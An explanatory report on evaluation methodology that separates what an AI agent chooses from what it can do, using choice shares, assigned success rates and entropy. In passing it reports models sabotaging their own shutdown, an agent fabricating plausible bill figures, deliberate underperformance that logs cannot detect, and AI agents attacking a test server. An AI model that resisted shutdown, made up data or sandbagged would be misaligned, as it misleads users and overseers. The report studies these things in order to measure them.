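# Separating what an AI agent prefers from what it can do in evaluations

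## How one success rate mixes choice and ability

An AI agent is a language model together with its harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs it in a loop of acting and seeing the result. Evaluators test an agent by setting it tasks and counting how many it completes. Most tasks can be done in more than one way, so the success rate depends both on which methods the agent chooses and on how well it carries them out. To separate the two, an evaluator has to record which method the agent chooses when it is free to choose, and also require it to use each method in turn.

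*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. The battery covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to altruism. A preference, as used here, is one narrow kind of propensity, a stable tendency to choose some ways of working over others under stated conditions. This describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that the agent wants or feels anything. Capability means how reliably the agent succeeds at something when someone directs it to do it and it tries.

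In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) predicted the success of six families of language models better by using capabilities and propensities together than by using either alone.

### One task, three ways of doing it

Suppose a company has a file of two hundred travel receipts and asks an AI agent for each department's March total. The agent can write a short script to add up the amounts, or open the file as a spreadsheet and enter a formula. It can also go to the company's expenses site, select the month and department in a web form, and copy down the totals. Each is an option, meaning a distinguishable way of acting that is open to the agent in the task. A checking program compares the final totals with the correct ones, regardless of how the agent got them.

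Each option can fail in a different way. A script may misread a date format, a formula may stop one row short, and an agent using the web form may leave February selected. An agent that is good at one option may not be good at the others.

The harness belongs in the definition of the agent because it changes the results. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) lists three systems that run Claude Opus 4.5 in different harnesses on three groups of tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work. Their overall success rates are 67.1%, 74.5% and 76.3%. *PACE* (2026) also warns that agent benchmarks can be sensitive to harness design and to noise in the test environment. A measured preference for scripts therefore belongs to this model in this harness, and may not hold if either changes.

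Agents have marked habits of this kind. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, gave 16 work tasks to 48 people and to four agent set-ups. The agents could click and type on screen as the people did, but they wrote programs, with a program-use rate of 93.8%, even for slides and logos, where the people used PowerPoint and similar software. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (2026) reports that models that code well also preferred running their own scripts to using ready-made clicks and keystrokes when testing websites. The framework's designers then left the ready-made operations out of the core tool set, arguing that code is more native to language models and more efficient. That may be right, but how often a model picks a tool is not by itself evidence of how well it uses the tool. Lim, Ju and colleagues (2026), in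 *CyBiasBench*, found that the two did not match in agents that attack test websites.

### The arithmetic of the mixture

Let an agent do N runs, and let n_i be the number of runs in which it picked option i. Of those n_i runs, c_i succeed. Then

- p_i = n_i / N is the share of choices that go to option i. The full set of shares is the agent's choice distribution, and it sums to 1.
- s_i = c_i / n_i is success when chosen, the success rate on the runs in which the agent itself picked option i.
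- S is the overall success rate, all successes divided by N.

Multiplying p_i by s_i cancels n_i and leaves c_i / N, the successes that option i contributed as a fraction of all runs. Adding these up over the options gives

S = Σ p_i s_i

This holds by arithmetic for any agent on any set of tasks, as long as every run counts under exactly one option. Runs that mix a script with a web form need their own option. If the agent never picks an option, s_i is undefined and the option adds nothing to S. An evaluator who only watches free choices then learns nothing about the agent's ability with that option.

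The identity cannot be run backwards. With three options there are two free shares, since the third follows from them, and three success rates. Five unknown quantities go into one number, and very different agents can arrive at the same one. Here are two invented agents on the receipts task:

| | Script | Formula | Web form | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, share of choices | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
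| Agent A, success when chosen | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Agent B, share of choices | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | |
| Agent B, success when chosen | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.54 |

For A the sum is 0.40 + 0.09 + 0.05, and for B it is 0.05 + 0.44 + 0.05, so each agent gets 540 of 1,000 runs right. Agent A is very good with formulas but hardly ever uses them. Agent B is mediocre at everything but slightly better with formulas, which it uses most of the time.

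Predicting what would happen if the agents chose differently also requires assuming that all tasks are alike. Then it makes no difference whether the agent picks the formula or the evaluator imposes it, so s_i equals q_i, success when assigned, which is the success rate of option i over all tasks when the evaluator assigns it. Real tasks differ, and Agent A might use formulas only for the easy files, in which case part of its 0.9 comes from the files being easy. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note the converse problem in existing propensity tests, which confuse tendency with ability when the situations vary in difficulty. Assuming identical tasks keeps the first example simple, and we drop the assumption once the evaluator starts assigning options.

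### What the mixture costs

A developer who sees only 0.54 has to guess whether to change the agent's choices or improve its skill. If the tasks are alike, moving a share d of the runs from option j to option i changes S by d(s_i − s_j), while improving the agent's success at option i changes S by p_i times the improvement. Telling agent A to use formulas every time therefore raises its score from 0.54 to 0.90, and may take only one sentence in its instructions. (The 0.36 difference is A's choice loss, which needs a more careful definition when tasks differ.) The same instruction would raise agent B's score only from 0.54 to 0.55. B needs more skill, and raising its success with formulas from 0.55 to 0.9 would bring its score to 0.82 with its choices unchanged. Training A on formulas would help very little, because it uses them in only one run in ten. Training A to reach 0.9 on scripts would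 raise its score to 0.86, but that is a lot of work when A can already do the same tasks with formulas.

Wang and colleagues describe a case of each kind of failure. One agent could not get the figures out of photographed bills and made up plausible ones. Given a record of how a person did the job, it viewed the bills one at a time, as the person had, and got the task right. Another agent got stuck navigating folders to reach the data. A record of the human procedure did not help, probably because the agent already knew the procedure but could not execute it. When a person fetched the files, the agent finished the analysis. These single demonstrations show that both kinds of failure occur but give little evidence of how common each is.

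Redirecting an agent to a different option helps only where the options differ in success. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) compared operating the same software through the graphical interface that people use (GUI) and through text commands (API), with the same model and tasks from four competitions. The two came within four points of each other in every competition, and the graphical interface did better in two. A developer would gain little by overruling the preference of an agent with results like those.

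Two agents with similar leaderboard scores may perform differently for a buyer whose workplace doesn't offer the same options as the test. Suppose a company's security rules forbid agents to run scripts, and each agent divides its runs between the two remaining options in the same proportions as before. Agent A then splits its runs evenly and scores 0.70, while Agent B still scores about 0.54. In a company that allows only scripts, both score 0.50.

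*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, contains a pair of agents much like this. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14.0%, and their mean scores, which give credit for partial progress, were both 0.495. Their main ways of working were nothing alike:

| Main way of working | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, APIs or direct file changes | 71.3% | 13.9% |
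| Visible interface | 4.6% | 26.9% |
| Deliberate mix of the two | 20.4% | 47.2% |

This matters to a buyer whose work happens in old web portals. But the figures don't establish another case like that of A and B, because they come from one run per task and, according to the benchmark's own analysis, "strategy is confounded with capability". An agent may write code on the tasks where code works, or because it is bad at clicking. The harnesses also differed. The Claude models had a built-in tool for operating the screen, while GPT-5.5 had to write its clicks and keystrokes as code, which may have pushed it towards programming. To find out how much each agent would lose without its usual method, an evaluator would have to test it with that method unavailable.

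The stakes are higher for a safety assessor. Suppose an agent completes a harmful act in one test run out of a thousand. It could get that rate by attempting the act in 0.2% of runs and succeeding half the time, or by attempting it in half of all runs and succeeding 0.2% of the time. In the first case the agent is able to do the act but rarely chooses to, so a change of prompt that raised attempts to 20% of runs would raise completed acts to 10%. In the second case even constant attempts would succeed only twice in a thousand runs, but a more skilful successor with the same tendency and a 50% success rate would do the harm in a quarter of its runs. The assessor therefore needs to work on what the first agent chooses and what could shift those choices, and to check the second agent's skill at every upgrade. How often the second agent tries is also a cause for alarm.

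A count of zero is even harder to interpret. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that could produce a harmful chemical synthesis route but never does so in testing, because no test that is safe to run brings it out. An assessor can't infer the tendency from general ability either. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that the two were largely unrelated, and that more capable models were not inherently safer under pressure. A high count can also mislead. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes experiments in which models often sabotaged their own shutdown, but later analysis traced much of that behaviour to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to prompt wording. This is why the definition of preference includes the stated conditions.

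### Two meanings of "forced choice"

"Forced choice" is the obvious name for a test in which the evaluator picks the option, and many researchers use it that way. *The benefit of choice on task performance*, a psychology study, contrasts free-choice tasks, which people select for themselves, with forced-choice tasks, which the experimenter imposes. In the forced trials of *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, participants saw several options but could select only the one that wasn't shaded out.

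Perception researchers use "forced choice" in a different sense, for a task in which the subject must pick one of the options. If an experimenter asks whether a faint signal was present, the answer depends both on how well the person sees and on how sure they like to be before saying yes. *Two choices good, four choices better* explains the usual solution, which is to ask which of several stimuli contained the signal, so that the person can't answer "I saw nothing". The same problem arises with animals. *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior* points out that a mouse that does not respond may be unable to do the task or may just not be motivated, and requiring it to report left or right every time removes that doubt. *High-Yield Methods for Accurate Two-Alternative Visual Psychophysics in Head-Fixed Mice* adds the option of holding still and calls the resulting task "unforced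 choice". The test items of Romero and colleagues are also forced-choice in this sense, because each lists three actions and the model picks one.

The two meanings are nearly opposite. In one, the experimenter removes the choice to measure performance, while in the other, the subject chooses but cannot abstain. An evaluation of agents may well include both, so they need different names. An assigned-option condition is a test condition in which the evaluator fixes the option, and a free-choice condition is one in which the agent picks it. A forced-choice question requires the agent to pick one of the listed answers.

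*MCPWorld* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet under both conditions. In one set of runs the model had only tools for the graphical interface, in another it had only functions that the applications exposed to it directly, and in a third it had both and chose between them at each step. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) also kept the model and the tasks fixed while changing the way of working, but it assigned all three ways it compared, so its results bear on ability and not on preference. Removing the other tools, as *MCPWorld* did, makes the assignment hard to evade. Instructing the agent is less reliable, because an agent told to use a formula can still write a script. Evaluators therefore also measure compliance, which is how much the agent uses its assigned option.

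Before any run, the evaluator decides what counts as an option and what counts as success. The agent then does one set of runs in which it chooses freely and another in which the evaluator assigns the option. Next, the evaluator uses a factorial design, an experiment that tests every combination of the chosen conditions, to find what affects choice and what affects success. The evaluator can then interpret choice and success together, and can practice on a published example, the study of attack agents. Agents that refuse or hold back need separate treatment, as do tests that must estimate preference and ability from the same answers. After that, the evaluator can judge how far to trust the separation.

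## Deciding what will count as preference and what as capability

Suppose the receipts agent opens the expenses site, finds that the month menu does not respond, and writes a script instead. One evaluator may record that the agent chose the script and succeeded, and count the run as evidence that it prefers scripts. Another may record that it chose the web form and failed, and count the same run as evidence that it is poor at using web forms. To avoid this, evaluators decide four things before the first run: the options, the range of tasks, what counts as trying, and what each number will be used to predict.

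The evaluator must be able to recognise each option from the log of the agent's actions, and needs a separate category for runs that fit no option. The evaluator must also decide how finely to divide the options. Suppose an agent writes Python in 40% of runs, uses shell commands in 40% and enters a formula in 20%. If Python and shell commands both count as scripts, the agent picks scripts four times as often as formulas, but if they count separately, no option has a majority. Either division is defensible, as long as the evaluator uses the same one for any agents being compared. Separating two methods makes sense if a company might allow one and forbid the other, or if they tend to fail for different reasons.

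A success rate is an average over a range of tasks, so it depends on the mix. If an agent gets the web form right in 90% of tasks that cover one month and 30% of tasks that span several, its success when assigned is 60% on an even mix, but 84% when nine tasks in ten cover one month. The evaluator should draw the tasks from the work that the results will apply to, and use the same range whether the agent chooses or not.

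A capability test measures ability only if the agent tries, so the evaluator needs a sign of trying that does not depend on success. For the web form, the sign might be that the agent loaded the page, selected a month and read at least one total. An agent that says the site is down without loading it has not tried. An evaluator who makes up the rule after the test may be tempted to attribute every failure to lack of effort, and then no result could lower the estimate of the agent's ability.

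Each measure also predicts what the agent would do on new tasks from the same range. The choice share, p_i, predicts how often the agent would pick option i if nobody interfered. Success when assigned, q_i, predicts how often it would succeed if it had to use option i on all of those tasks. Success when chosen, s_i, predicts how often it would succeed on only the tasks where it would pick option i anyway. A company that plans to let the agent choose needs p_i and s_i, while one that plans to require a particular option needs q_i.

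### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Philosophers call a property of this "what would happen if" kind a disposition. A wine glass standing safely on a shelf is fragile because it would probably break if something struck it hard enough. Voudouris and colleagues argue that capabilities and propensities are both dispositions. To measure one, the evaluator holds the system fixed, varies the context and estimates

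P(v | c, θ)

which is the probability of behaviour v in context c for a system with hidden properties θ. On their account, capabilities and propensities differ in which features of the context matter. A capability shows in how behaviour changes with the demands of the task, such as the number of steps in a calculation. A propensity shows in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as whether anyone seems to be watching.

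A benchmark score replaces this relationship with one number. Voudouris and colleagues imagine people with no theory of heat who want to know the temperature of a cup of tea. They dip in some marked tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and their own hands, and find that five of the eight indicators respond. They conclude that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. Hotter tea would get a higher score, but the score depends on which indicators happened to be available and can't be used to predict how another set would respond. A score of 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems has the same defect, because it doesn't show whether the model failed on long problems, abstract ones or ones with large numbers.

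Tests of propensity often show only that a behaviour is possible. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, look for the worst case in a few contexts they have chosen for the purpose. When they find one, they still do not know whether the system would behave that way regularly or only under contrived provocation.

Voudouris and colleagues ask evaluators to do four things instead:

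1. Say exactly which system the measurement is about. A model behind a safety filter is like a glass in a padded box, and a test of the two together does not measure the fragility of the glass.
2. Propose which features of the context cause the behaviour to change.
3. Put those features on a scale before testing, without using the system's own results. If "difficult" just means "what the system gets wrong", the measurement is circular.
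4. Vary the features systematically, with repeated runs, and map how the probability of the behaviour changes.

For arithmetic, they suggest varying the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the complexity of the carrying. The result could be the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. For a propensity to give out forbidden advice under pressure, they suggest varying how well the user justifies the request, how urgent the user's need seems, and whether there are signs of oversight.

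Their argument is conceptual and relies on invented examples, not experiments, and they accept that nobody yet has a good theory of which features matter for AI systems. They also grant that benchmark averages are useful for narrow engineering purposes. If a company draws its test tasks at random from its own work, the average success rate is what it wants to know, at least until the work changes.

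Their division between demands and incentives needs some adjustment when an agent chooses among options. An agent may write a script to add up 2,000 receipts but add up twelve by hand, so a change in demand can affect its choice as well as its success. An incentive can also affect both, if an agent works more carefully when it expects a check. It is therefore better to use the log to measure preference by which option the agent picked and capability by whether it completed the task, and to test how demands and incentives affect each.

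### The wording of the EU Code of Practice

European regulators use the same pair of terms. Independent experts wrote the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for that purpose, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

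The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the chapter for providers of the most advanced models, lists capabilities and propensities separately among the possible sources of large-scale risk. It lists fourteen kinds of capability but doesn't define the word. It also lists ten propensities, which "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Deception appears on both lists, as a capability (the ability to deceive) and as a propensity (a tendency to use that ability harmfully).

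The Code classifies some things differently from this report. It counts "lack of performance reliability" as a propensity. This report treats it as part of capability, so an agent that succeeds with the web form in six out of ten assigned runs has a capability of 0.6 with that option. An evaluator who reports under the Code should therefore give the success rates and test conditions along with the label.

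The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* also lists affordances separately, including the tools a model has access to. Being able to use a tool is a capability, and having access to it is an affordance. The lists have no entry for a tendency to pick one tool over another, though they are open-ended. The Code cites access to additional tools as an example of a change that may require a provider to update its risk report.

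### What can lie behind a choice

An agent that writes scripts in eight runs out of ten may do so for several reasons. It may like scripts, meaning only that it keeps choosing them when nothing else favours them. It may expect them to work best, or use them out of habit. It may take the wording of the task as a hint to use them, or not know that an expenses site exists.

All of these produce the same p_i, and all of them can give the agent a stable preference under one set of conditions. They matter because they lead to different predictions about what would change the choice. A developer could deal with ignorance by adding a line to the tool descriptions, but that line would do little against a habit. Each cause calls for its own test:

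| Possible cause | What the evaluator changes | What the agent does if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing about the other options | Lists every option in neutral words and random order | Starts to use the others |
| Reading the instruction as a hint | Changes "work out the totals" to "look up the totals", with the same work to do | Changes its choice with the wording |
| Believing that the option will work | Shows a true record in which another option succeeds more often | Moves to the more successful option |
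| Habit | Gives the tools and file type unfamiliar names, and explains what each does | Loses its usual pattern of choice |
| Liking the option | Makes all options equally successful, shows the agent that they are, and then adds steps to the favourite | Keeps the favourite at first and gives it up as the extra work grows |

Each test can change the agent's choice for a reason other than the one it is meant to test. An agent may take a table of success rates as a hint to use whichever option is at the top. The evaluator can check this by showing the agent, in other runs, a table in which the options do equally well. If the choice shifts just as much, the agent was probably responding to the presence of the table rather than the figures in it.

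Habit and liking are the hardest to tell apart, because neither depends on what the agent expects to succeed. Renaming the options helps because a habit, as defined here, depends on familiar cues, while a liking depends on what the option does. But the test shows very little if the model recognises a renamed Python tool. A preference may also have several causes. If listing the options lowers the share of scripts from 80% to 60%, ignorance explains some of the original preference, and the other tests apply to what remains.

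### Two hard cases

An agent may avoid a web form because it is bad at using it. Suppose it picks the form in 2% of free runs and succeeds in 40% of runs where the evaluator assigns it. Under the definitions used here, the avoidance is a preference and the 40% success rate measures a capability, even if low ability causes the avoidance. The evaluator can test whether it does by making the agent better at the form, perhaps by giving it a clearer view of the screen. If its success rate on assigned runs rises to 85% and it then picks the form in 30% of free runs, its avoidance depended on its ability. If it still picks the form in 2%, the cause may lie elsewhere, or the agent may be mistaken about how good it has become.

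*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, an essay released in early 2024 as work in progress, distinguishes propensities by their "capability-dependence", or how much they depend on what a model can do. Honesty, or telling people what one believes, depends on capability very little, while truthfulness, or telling people what is true, depends on it a lot, because an equally honest model becomes more truthful as it learns more. Avoiding the web form would be a propensity with high capability-dependence. According to the essay, trends in such measures are easy to misread when models improve. If a new version of the agent uses web forms more often, its developer should check whether the agent has become more skilled at using them before describing the change as one of preference.

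The other hard case is an agent that succeeds at something only when told to do it. It never chooses to enter a spreadsheet formula on its own, but it succeeds in 90% of runs when told to use one, so it has the capability.

An instruction may supply some of the skill. "Use a spreadsheet formula" only names the option, but "sum column D where column B is March" supplies much of the solution. The evaluator should test both instructions. If the agent succeeds after the short one, it knew the method and did not choose it. If it needs the long one, the 90% result reflects the agent and that instruction together. An agent in the study by Wang and colleagues comes closer to the second case, because it read photographed bills correctly only after it had a record of how a person did the job.

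How much help to give the agent depends on what the result is for. A company should test the agent with the instructions its staff will actually give. For dangerous abilities, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets a stricter standard, which requires providers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, for example by adjusting prompts and tools or by further training. By that standard, an ability that appears only after detailed instructions still counts if an attacker could write them.

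### Why behaviour does not reveal both aim and ability

It is natural to go on from the tests of a choice to ask what the agent is after and how good it is at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot answer both. They wrote about people, but nothing in the proof requires the agent to be human. They describe an aim by a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation. A planner is whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, well or badly. The agent's policy is the full list of what it does in every situation. The argument runs as follows:

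1. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer would add nothing.
2. A planner and a reward function explain the policy if that planner, given that reward function, produces it.
3. If the observer assumes nothing about how rational the agent is, any rule that turns reward functions into policies could be its planner.
4. One such rule ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. It explains the policy equally well with any reward function at all.
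5. The policy therefore rules out no reward function. The observer cannot tell what the agent is after, or how well it pursues it.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. They show that this does not help:

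6. Running a planner on its reward function gives back the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
7. Some absurd explanations are hardly any longer than that. In one, the agent values nothing and acts by reflex. In another, it values exactly what it does at each moment. In a third, it hates exactly what it does and always picks what it hates most. Each takes the policy and adds a few lines of code.
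8. Absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest.
9. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite, made by reversing the reward function and having the planner get everything backwards. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is about as long.

The steps about simplicity require a programming language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding a maximum, take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Even if the conjecture is wrong, simplicity cannot distinguish an aim from its opposite.

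Suppose an agent gets the totals right in 90% of runs with a script and 50% with a web form, and it always uses the script. The company then repairs the form, which raises the success rate with it to 95%, and the agent switches to the form. At least three explanations fit this behavior. The most obvious is that the agent wants correct totals and picks the option most likely to give them. It may instead want wrong totals but be so bad at planning that it always picks the option least likely to give them. Or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule about which to use when. Each explanation can be made to fit any further observation in the same way.

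Most people would dismiss the idea of an agent that wants wrong totals, because it seems absurd that anything would plan so badly so consistently. That judgement may well be right, but it does not come from the log. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions, beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### What experiments add

Unlike the observer in the proof, who knows everything the agent would do, an evaluator knows very little of the agent's policy. The evaluator can learn more of it by testing what the agent does when the form works, when the tools have new names or when someone assigns the option. These experiments may show that two agents that behave alike in ordinary use have different policies.

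Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker hand as an example. Alice has a full house and calls a confident bet from Bob, who can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. In practice, watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which she wants. But they point out that this works only because we already assume a great deal when we interpret other people.

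An evaluator can measure choice shares and assigned success rates without identifying the agent's hidden aim. The evaluator counts which options the agent picks and how many totals the checking program accepts. The program applies the evaluator's standard of success, which may differ from the agent's. The theorem doesn't prevent either count, but it is an obstacle to inferring what the agent wants from a high choice share p_i, or what it can't do from a low success rate q_i.

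Inferring a lack of ability from a low success rate assumes that the agent was trying. Evaluators can use the log to rule out an agent that never loaded the page, but not one that completes every step and deliberately copies down a wrong figure. They also assume that assigning an option changes only the option. If the words "use the web form" also make the agent more careful, q_i includes the effect of the extra care. The tests for the causes of a choice assume that an agent that moves to the option with the best record is seeking success, although an agent that sought failure and planned backwards would do the same. Any prediction about ordinary use assumes that the agent will behave as it did in the test. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions by varying the wording and the setting, but they can't remove all of them by collecting more behaviour.

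### Whether "preference" claims too much

Some readers will object to using the word "preference" for a language model. In ordinary speech, a person's preference explains their choices and carries over from one situation to the next. A model's choices can shift with the format of a prompt, and its training rewards it for giving the answer a grader wants, so "habit in a particular context" might seem more accurate. Usage in the field gives the objection some support, since *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* classes preference evaluations as tests of motivation, separate from tests of behaviour.

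But the same essay defines propensities as relative priorities between kinds of behaviour, judged by what the model does and not by its motives. That meaning is enough here. The effect of forbidding scripts, or of telling agent A to use formulas every time, depends on how often the agent picks each option and how well it does with it, whether or not it has desires. Using the word "habit" would also assume a cause, when a choice may equally come from a belief or a hint.

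The objection is right that stability should be tested. Suppose an agent writes scripts in 80% of runs when the script tool comes first in its list of tools, and in 30% when it comes last. Its choice distribution then depends on the order of the tools, and it has no general preference for scripts. An evaluator who reports only the 80% should say that the script tool came first.

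## Measuring what the agent chooses when it is free to choose

In the free-choice runs, the evaluator counts which options the agent uses. Before the first run, the evaluator writes rules for counting each listed option in the log.

The rules for the receipts agent can be short. Running a program that reads the receipts file counts as a script, entering a formula in a cell counts as a formula, and loading the expenses site counts as the web form. Listing the files in a folder doesn't count towards any option, because the agent does that whichever one it chooses afterwards. A few pilot runs will show where the rules are unclear, for instance when a script writes a formula into the spreadsheet. The evaluator then finalizes the rules and discards the pilot runs. If software sorts the logs, somebody should check a sample by hand, as Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) did for 100 random samples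 in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*.

The instruction gives the agent the goal but not the method. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the files and no memory of earlier runs. The evaluator then fills in a table like this one from the agent's actions rather than its closing message, because an agent that reports adding up the totals "in the spreadsheet" may have run a script.

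| Session | Attempt | Option | How the attempt ended | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Script | Agent finished | Correct |
| 2 | 1 | Web form | Month menu did not respond | None |
| 2 | 2 | Script | Agent finished | Correct |
| 3 | 1 | Formula | Model provider's service overloaded | None |
| 4 | 1 | Formula | Agent finished | Wrong |

### First moves, attempts and sessions

If the evaluator counts only the agent's first move, Session 2 is a web form. If the evaluator counts every attempt, it is one web form and one script, and if the evaluator counts only the method that produced the answer, it is a script.

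The first move is usually the best measure of preference, because nothing has gone wrong yet to push the agent towards another option. To see what the agent does after a setback, the evaluator also needs to look at its later attempts. A company that wants to know which tools its agents will end up relying on may care most about the whole session.

Pooling attempts across sessions can misrepresent an agent's preference, because sessions with more retries count for more. Suppose the agent does ten sessions. In eight of them it writes a script that works the first time, and in each of the other two it tries the web form sixteen times before giving up. It chose scripts in 80% of sessions, but 32 of its 40 attempts used the web form, so pooling the attempts would show an 80% preference for the web form. To prevent this, the evaluator can calculate each method's share of attempts within each session,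 then average those shares across sessions, which gives every session the same weight. The sample size is still ten sessions, because sixteen tries in a row at the same form are not sixteen independent choices.

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately weak server, with the same prompt, nearly the same harness and a limit of 25 steps per run. The server had a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a guessable password and a file server open to anyone. GPT-4o-mini attacked the file server first in 82% of runs, which suggests a firm preference about where to start. It seems to have had no usual way of continuing, since its 100 runs followed 98 different sequences of attack stages, but its runs averaged 24 steps, and sequences that long rarely repeat exactly.

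The harness also affected the later steps by instructing a model to move on after three steps in a row on the same kind of attack. A count of attempts would therefore understate how long the model would have persisted. The first moves are better evidence of preference, though still imperfect, because the prompt listed the web attack first and the file server last. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which usually began with the web shop, may just have followed the list. GPT-4o-mini did not follow it, and neither did Qwen2.5-Coder, which began with the file server in 63% of runs. Erdem does not try to explain this difference between the models.

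### Crashes, outages and broken menus

While Erdem was testing Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's service ran short of capacity, and 91 of 1,135 calls to the model returned an "overloaded" error. These errors cut short 39 of the 100 runs. The harness did not retry the failed calls and logged them under the same label as refusals, so an early draft of the study reported a 42% refusal rate for Claude. Erdem later checked the full logs and found that all 91 entries contained the same error message. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" found no refusals by Claude.

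Claude broke into all three services in all 61 runs that the outage did not cut short, so the interruptions were not evidence of inability either. Its success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are excluded. The outage also inflated the study's "give-up rate", the share of runs that ended within three steps. Claude's rate was 29%, but most of those runs ended because of the outage.

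Logging why a run stopped separately from what the agent chose and whether it succeeded would have helped. The simplest remedy for an outage is to rerun the task once the service is back. Dropping interrupted runs is riskier, because a session that makes more calls has more chances to hit an outage. If web-form sessions are long, dropping the interrupted ones removes web forms more often than scripts. In session 3 of the table, the agent had already picked the formula when the service failed, so that choice can stay in the count of first moves, with success left blank.

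A menu that does not respond is harder to classify because the site may be broken or the agent may be clicking in the wrong place. The evaluator can replay the agent's clicks on a site known to work, or have a person try the same menu at the time. If the menu works for the person, the failure is the agent's.

Files left over from earlier runs can affect later ones without causing a visible error. In Erdem's study, a tool that the models used to probe the web shop saved its findings to disk, so 398 of the 400 runs began with some of that work already done. Erdem estimates that this saved 5 to 30 seconds and did not change the number of steps. Leftover files could distort an evaluation of choice more, because an agent that finds an old script in the folder may run it just because it is there.

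### Turning the choices into numbers

With a clean log, the evaluator can describe the choices in four ways.

The selection rate of an option is the fraction of runs in which the agent used it. If every run counts under exactly one option, this is the same as the share p_i, and the rates add up to 1. If a run can use several options, the rates can add up to more than 1. Twist and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the initial code of a program with a graphical interface, and it used JavaScript in 72% of responses, Dart in 38%, Python in 14% and C++ in 3%. These selection rates add up to 127%, so they are not a choice distribution, which the next three measures need.

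The largest share is the fraction of an agent's runs that use the option it chooses most often. Agent A uses scripts in 0.8 of its runs, formulas in 0.1 and the web form in 0.1, so its largest share is 0.8.

Shannon entropy measures how spread out the choices are over all the options:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For agent A this is 0.258 + 0.332 + 0.332, or 0.92 bits. With three options, entropy ranges from 0, when an agent always picks the same one, to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, when it picks each equally often. Entropy also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the options. If half of agent A's scripts are in Python and half are shell commands, counting them separately raises its entropy to 1.72 bits, even though its behavior is the same.

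Agent B chooses formulas in 80% of runs and the other two options in 10% each, so it has exactly the same largest share and entropy as agent A. Neither number shows which option an agent favours. To compare two agents, the evaluator can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call their choice distributions P and Q, and let M be the average of the two. Then

JSD = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

The average shares for A and B are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. Subtracting 0.92 leaves a divergence of 0.45 bits. The divergence ranges from 0, for two agents with identical shares, to 1, for two that never pick the same option. If someone tosses a coin to decide which agent to run, and an observer sees only which option the agent picked, the divergence is the average amount of information the observer gains about which agent it was.

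All of these come from a limited number of runs. If an agent writes scripts in 16 of 20 runs, a standard 95% interval for the true share is 58% to 92%. With 80 of 100 runs, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

Entropy has a further problem, because with few observations it comes out too low on average. In a small sample, options that the agent picks only occasionally may not appear at all, and the choices look more concentrated than they are. For K options and N independent choices, the shortfall is roughly

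(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

With 10 categories and 20 attempts, the shortfall is 9 / 27.7, or about 0.32 bits. An agent that divides its choices evenly among ten options has an entropy of 3.32 bits, but estimates from 20 attempts will average about 3.0 bits. With 200 attempts, the shortfall is only 0.03 bits. An evaluator who compares an agent with 20 attempts to one with 200 may therefore find a difference in pickiness that comes entirely from the sample sizes. Adding the shortfall back helps, but the formula is approximate and assumes independent choices. If the 20 attempts come from four sessions, the true shortfall is probably larger.

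The measured divergence, by contrast, tends to come out too high, because two samples from the same agent rarely match exactly. With 10 options and 20 choices in each sample, two identical agents will appear about 0.16 bits apart on average. To check for this, the evaluator can pool both agents' runs, split them at random into two groups, measure the divergence between the groups, and repeat this many times. If the random groups are often as far apart as the real agents, the data do not show that the agents differ.

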